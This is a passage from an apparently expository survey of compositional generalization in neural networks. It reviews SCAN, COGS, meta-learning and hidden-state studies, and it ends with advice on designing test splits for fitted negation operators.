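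"Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in other commands. "Walk left" means turning left and then walking, so the networks had seen that action used in longer sequences. But one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and still failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". All 45 errors in that run involved joining either "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command, so they weren't occasional mistakes in applying a general rule.

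Lake and Baroni also compared the networks' hidden states for different commands. The state for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while the closest command to "jump" reached only 0.15. A "twice" operator fitted to the states for "run", "walk" and "look" would probably fail on "jump", because the state for "jump" would be unlike anything in the fitting data. The cause would be the network's representation of "jump" rather than the operator's form.

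With 8 different combinations containing "jump" in the training data, accuracy on the others was 38.3 percent. It rose to 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. A learner that had a rule for "twice" should need only one example showing that "jump" is a verb like "walk".

Success on SCAN isn't conclusive either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the test doesn't necessarily require strong generalization, and Vegner and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores.

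### New words and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. Kim and Linzen left 21 kinds of combination out of the training data. Their networks scored 96 to 99 percent on a random test set but only 16 to 35 percent on the missing combinations.

The transformer's results varied widely by type. The middle column shows results when the training data had one example of each word to be generalized, and the last column shows results with 100 examples.

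| Training → test | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verb in the active → in the passive | 99% | 99% |
| Noun as object → as subject | 87% | 86% |
| Noun as subject → as object | 31% | 86% |
| Noun on its own → as subject | 17% | 83% |
| "The cake on the plate" as object → as subject | 0% | 0% |
| Clauses nested up to 2 deep → 3 to 12 deep | 0% | 0% |

The first four rows test lexical generalization, in which a known word fills a new place in a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. The last two rows test structural generalization, in which the structure is new. More examples of the words made no difference in these two rows.

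Kim and Linzen concluded that combining structures is especially hard for such networks. Later work suggests that much of the difficulty came from the data. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores. For example, the formulas number each noun by its position in the sentence. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" never began a training sentence, so a network could learn that low numbers don't occur in such phrases.

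Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point to a more interesting cause. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, so a network has little reason to learn that all noun phrases are interchangeable. They added other kinds to the training data and tested "the cake on the plate" as a subject again:

| Training data | Accuracy |
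|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with more sentences | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" added | 16.8% |
| Adjectives and relative clauses added | 55.4% |
| Plurals added | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses and two invented kinds of phrase added | 92.4% |

The test structure never appeared as a subject in training. The first row also shows that adding 60 percent more sentences of the old kinds didn't help. Moisio and colleagues varied the number of verbs and the number of structures separately in a version of SCAN, and found that new structures were no harder than new verbs.

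This is strong evidence against a built-in inability. It also suggests that an analyst who wants a general negation operator should fit it to many kinds of sentences, because thousands more sentences about cities may add very little.

Researchers disagree about whether the original test was fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that training data should show each operation applied to every form of argument that appears in the test. By that standard, testing a new structure is unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand new structures all the time. On their view, a network that fails the test still lacks the rule, even if its training data didn't contain enough information to determine it.

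### Learning from many small languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried to produce systematic behaviour by training a transformer on many related tasks, a method called meta-learning for compositionality. As Goodale and Mascarenhas describe it, each training item is a small invented language with four words for coloured discs and three words that act on them, such as "blicket", which might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". The network receives several translated examples and a query as one string, and has to translate the query.

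Word meanings change from item to item, so memorizing them doesn't help. In the test, the examples show one colour word only on its own, as SCAN did with "jump", and the query combines it with the words that act on discs. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic and concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that this result concerns only behaviour, and they found that the behaviour was much less systematic than reported. They generated 100 new queries for the same test language and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one query, its accuracy was 62 percent when green was the colour seen only on its own and 16 percent when yellow was.

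The network also depended heavily on the range of rules in its training. It had learned rules that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it couldn't learn a rule that repeats a disc nine times, or even once. When the examples included such a rule, the network failed even on queries whose answers it could have copied from the examples.

Some of the wrong answers may come from ambiguity. On the query that Goodale and Mascarenhas studied most closely, 24 percent of the answers fitted another way of grouping the words, although the examples favour the intended grouping. But ambiguity can't explain why accuracy depended on the colour. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new queries, so we don't know how human performance would compare.

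### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Many specialized methods now solve SCAN and COGS almost perfectly. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), they need either extra training data or drastic changes to the network that may not work elsewhere.

Small language models still fail on some held-out combinations after ordinary fine-tuning. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared training on correct answers with further training that rewards a correct final output. The table shows results for the better of their two reward schemes on each test.

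| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with rewards | 23.4% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | 18.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards | 22.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% |

The results on length are close to the 20.8 percent that a tiny recurrent network reached in 2017. But both models in the table date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so these results don't show that the benchmarks remain unsolved.

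A perfect score from a leading model would be hard to interpret because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, nobody outside the developer knows which combinations were in its training data. Moisio and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained models handled phrases like "the cake on the plate" well as subjects. That combination wasn't held out for those models, since the structure had appeared in the ordinary text they were trained on.

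### From answers to hidden states

Two studies from 2026 connect these tests to hidden states. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du trained small transformers on a language like SCAN and fitted operators that predict the hidden state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the states for its parts. In experiments that added meaningless words to the training data, the operators' error accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on held-out commands. Training the transformers to reduce this error also improved their accuracy (p = 0.023).

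This result may not show that networks generalize better when their states combine in a regular way, because the error may reflect how easy the states are to fit. An and Du define the target state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for "jump" and "twice", and the operator they use in training receives both of those states. An operator that averaged its inputs would therefore have an error of 0 in any network, even one that handled "twice" badly. A better target would be the state at the end of "jump twice", with the input taken from a separate run on "jump" alone.

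Cao and Wang (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*. They fine-tuned T5-small, an older language model, to translate sentences into formulas such as help(agent=freya, theme=kira). The training data contained passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but none with both. The model translated all the held-out sentences correctly, including those that combined the two.

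Cao and Wang then found that they could read who fills which role from the hidden states. Changing this signal altered the output more than matched control changes did. So this model seems to represent and use roles separately from the names that fill them, at least for this narrow set of sentences.

They also tested their procedure on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the signal. In 34 of them, it didn't. Treating every readable signal as used gave 13 false positives, relying on interventions without further checks gave 7, and the full procedure gave 1. The full procedure also identified all 7 cases in which the model did use the signal.

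### Finding "not" and finding its scope

Negation suits such tests because it reverses entailment, so that "no animal ran" entails "no dog ran". Researchers can train a model on "dog" and "animal" without negation and on other word pairs with negation, then test it on "dog" and "animal" with negation. Geiger et al., Yanaka et al. and Goodwin et al. all published inference tests with held-out combinations in 2020. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) note that this work measured only behaviour, and they use function vectors to study representations.

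A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task without instructions or examples. To compute one, researchers

1. give the model prompts with examples of a task, such as "old → young",
2. identify the attention heads whose output most helps the model do the task,
3. average each head's output at the last token over many prompts, and
4. add up these averages.

They then add the result v to the hidden state h of a new prompt without examples, so that h′ = h + v, and check whether the model performs the task. A related method, the task vector, replaces the hidden state at the last token with one from a prompt with examples.

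Because the same v goes into every prompt, it can at most trigger an operation that later layers carry out.

Yanaka and Yamamoto used two tasks that are needed to understand negation. The first is to find the negation word in a sentence. The second is to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". They tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on 1,078 sentences from reviews, giving the models ten examples in the prompt:

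| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Write out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (everything from "not" onwards) |
| Put the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (same rule) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (last word of the sentence) |

The vector experiments used only the sentences that a model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt. On these sentences, with no examples in the prompt, the best vectors let GPT-J find the negation word about 90 percent of the time and Qwen3 about 80 percent. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50 percent, depending on the model, the format and the kind of vector.

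The high scores for finding the negation word are less impressive than they look, because always answering "not" would be right for 64.7 percent of all the sentences, and possibly for more of those that remained after filtering. A vector that just made the model more likely to output "not" could therefore do well. Yanaka and Yamamoto don't report separate scores for sentences with "no" or "n't", which would settle whether the vectors did more than that.

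The low scores for scope are also hard to interpret. Answers about scope often have several words, which may be hard to trigger with one vector. The filtering removed about three quarters of the sentences from GPT-J's test on the last word. Both models are also small, and larger ones may well do better. But scope is essential for compound statements, because "not (P and Q)" and "(not P) and Q" contain the same parts and differ only in what "not" applies to.

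### Choosing a split for a fitted operator

The same principles apply when an analyst fits a negation operator to hidden states. Suppose the operator should negate "P and Q", where P is "Paris is in France" and Q is "gold is a metal". The analyst can hold out different kinds of examples, and success on each kind rules out a different shortcut.

| Split | Fitting data | Test | What success rules out |
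|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | Many pairs of statements, including P and Q in other pairs | "P and Q" | Memorizing whole sentences |
| New arguments | Pairs that never include P or Q | "P and Q" | Learning a separate change for each statement |
| New topics | Pairs about cities | Pairs about chemistry | Relying on features of one topic |
| New wordings of "not" | Targets with "It is not the case that" | Targets with "It is false that" | Adding traces of one phrase |
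| Already negated inputs | Other pairs, in both directions | "Not (P and Q)" as the input | Pushing every state towards "negated" |
| Nested operators | "Not" and "and", each on simple statements | "Not" applied to the output of "and" | Working only on states like those in the fitting data |

The first split resembles SCAN's random split and is the easiest to pass. Kletz and colleagues' Negator passed a version of the second split that used unseen verbs, but it failed on verbs that were already negated. Bowman and colleagues' tests on longer expressions are closest to the last split, but they did not use fitted operators.

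Distance alone can be a misleading score when the test uses new wordings. The operator's output may be far from the state for "It is false that P and Q" just because the words differ. The analyst can instead check whether the output is closer to that state than to the state for "It is true that P and Q", which differs by only one word.

Nested statements also need a balanced mix of truth values. An operator might negate only P, or produce "(not P) and Q":

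| P | Q | not (P and Q) | not P | (not P) and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | false |

If the pairs follow Marks and Tegmark's sampling for "and", half of them fall in the first row, where all three columns agree. An operator that ignored Q would be right 79 percent of the time, and one that computed "(not P) and Q" would be right 71 percent of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each row would expose both errors, because each operator is always wrong when P is true and Q is false.

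Some faulty operators can score perfectly on "not (P and Q)". The best affine "and" from the theory section, followed by 1 − x, would pass this test, but that "and" fails when both of its inputs are compound. An analyst therefore has to test several nested forms, including "(P and Q) and (R and S)".
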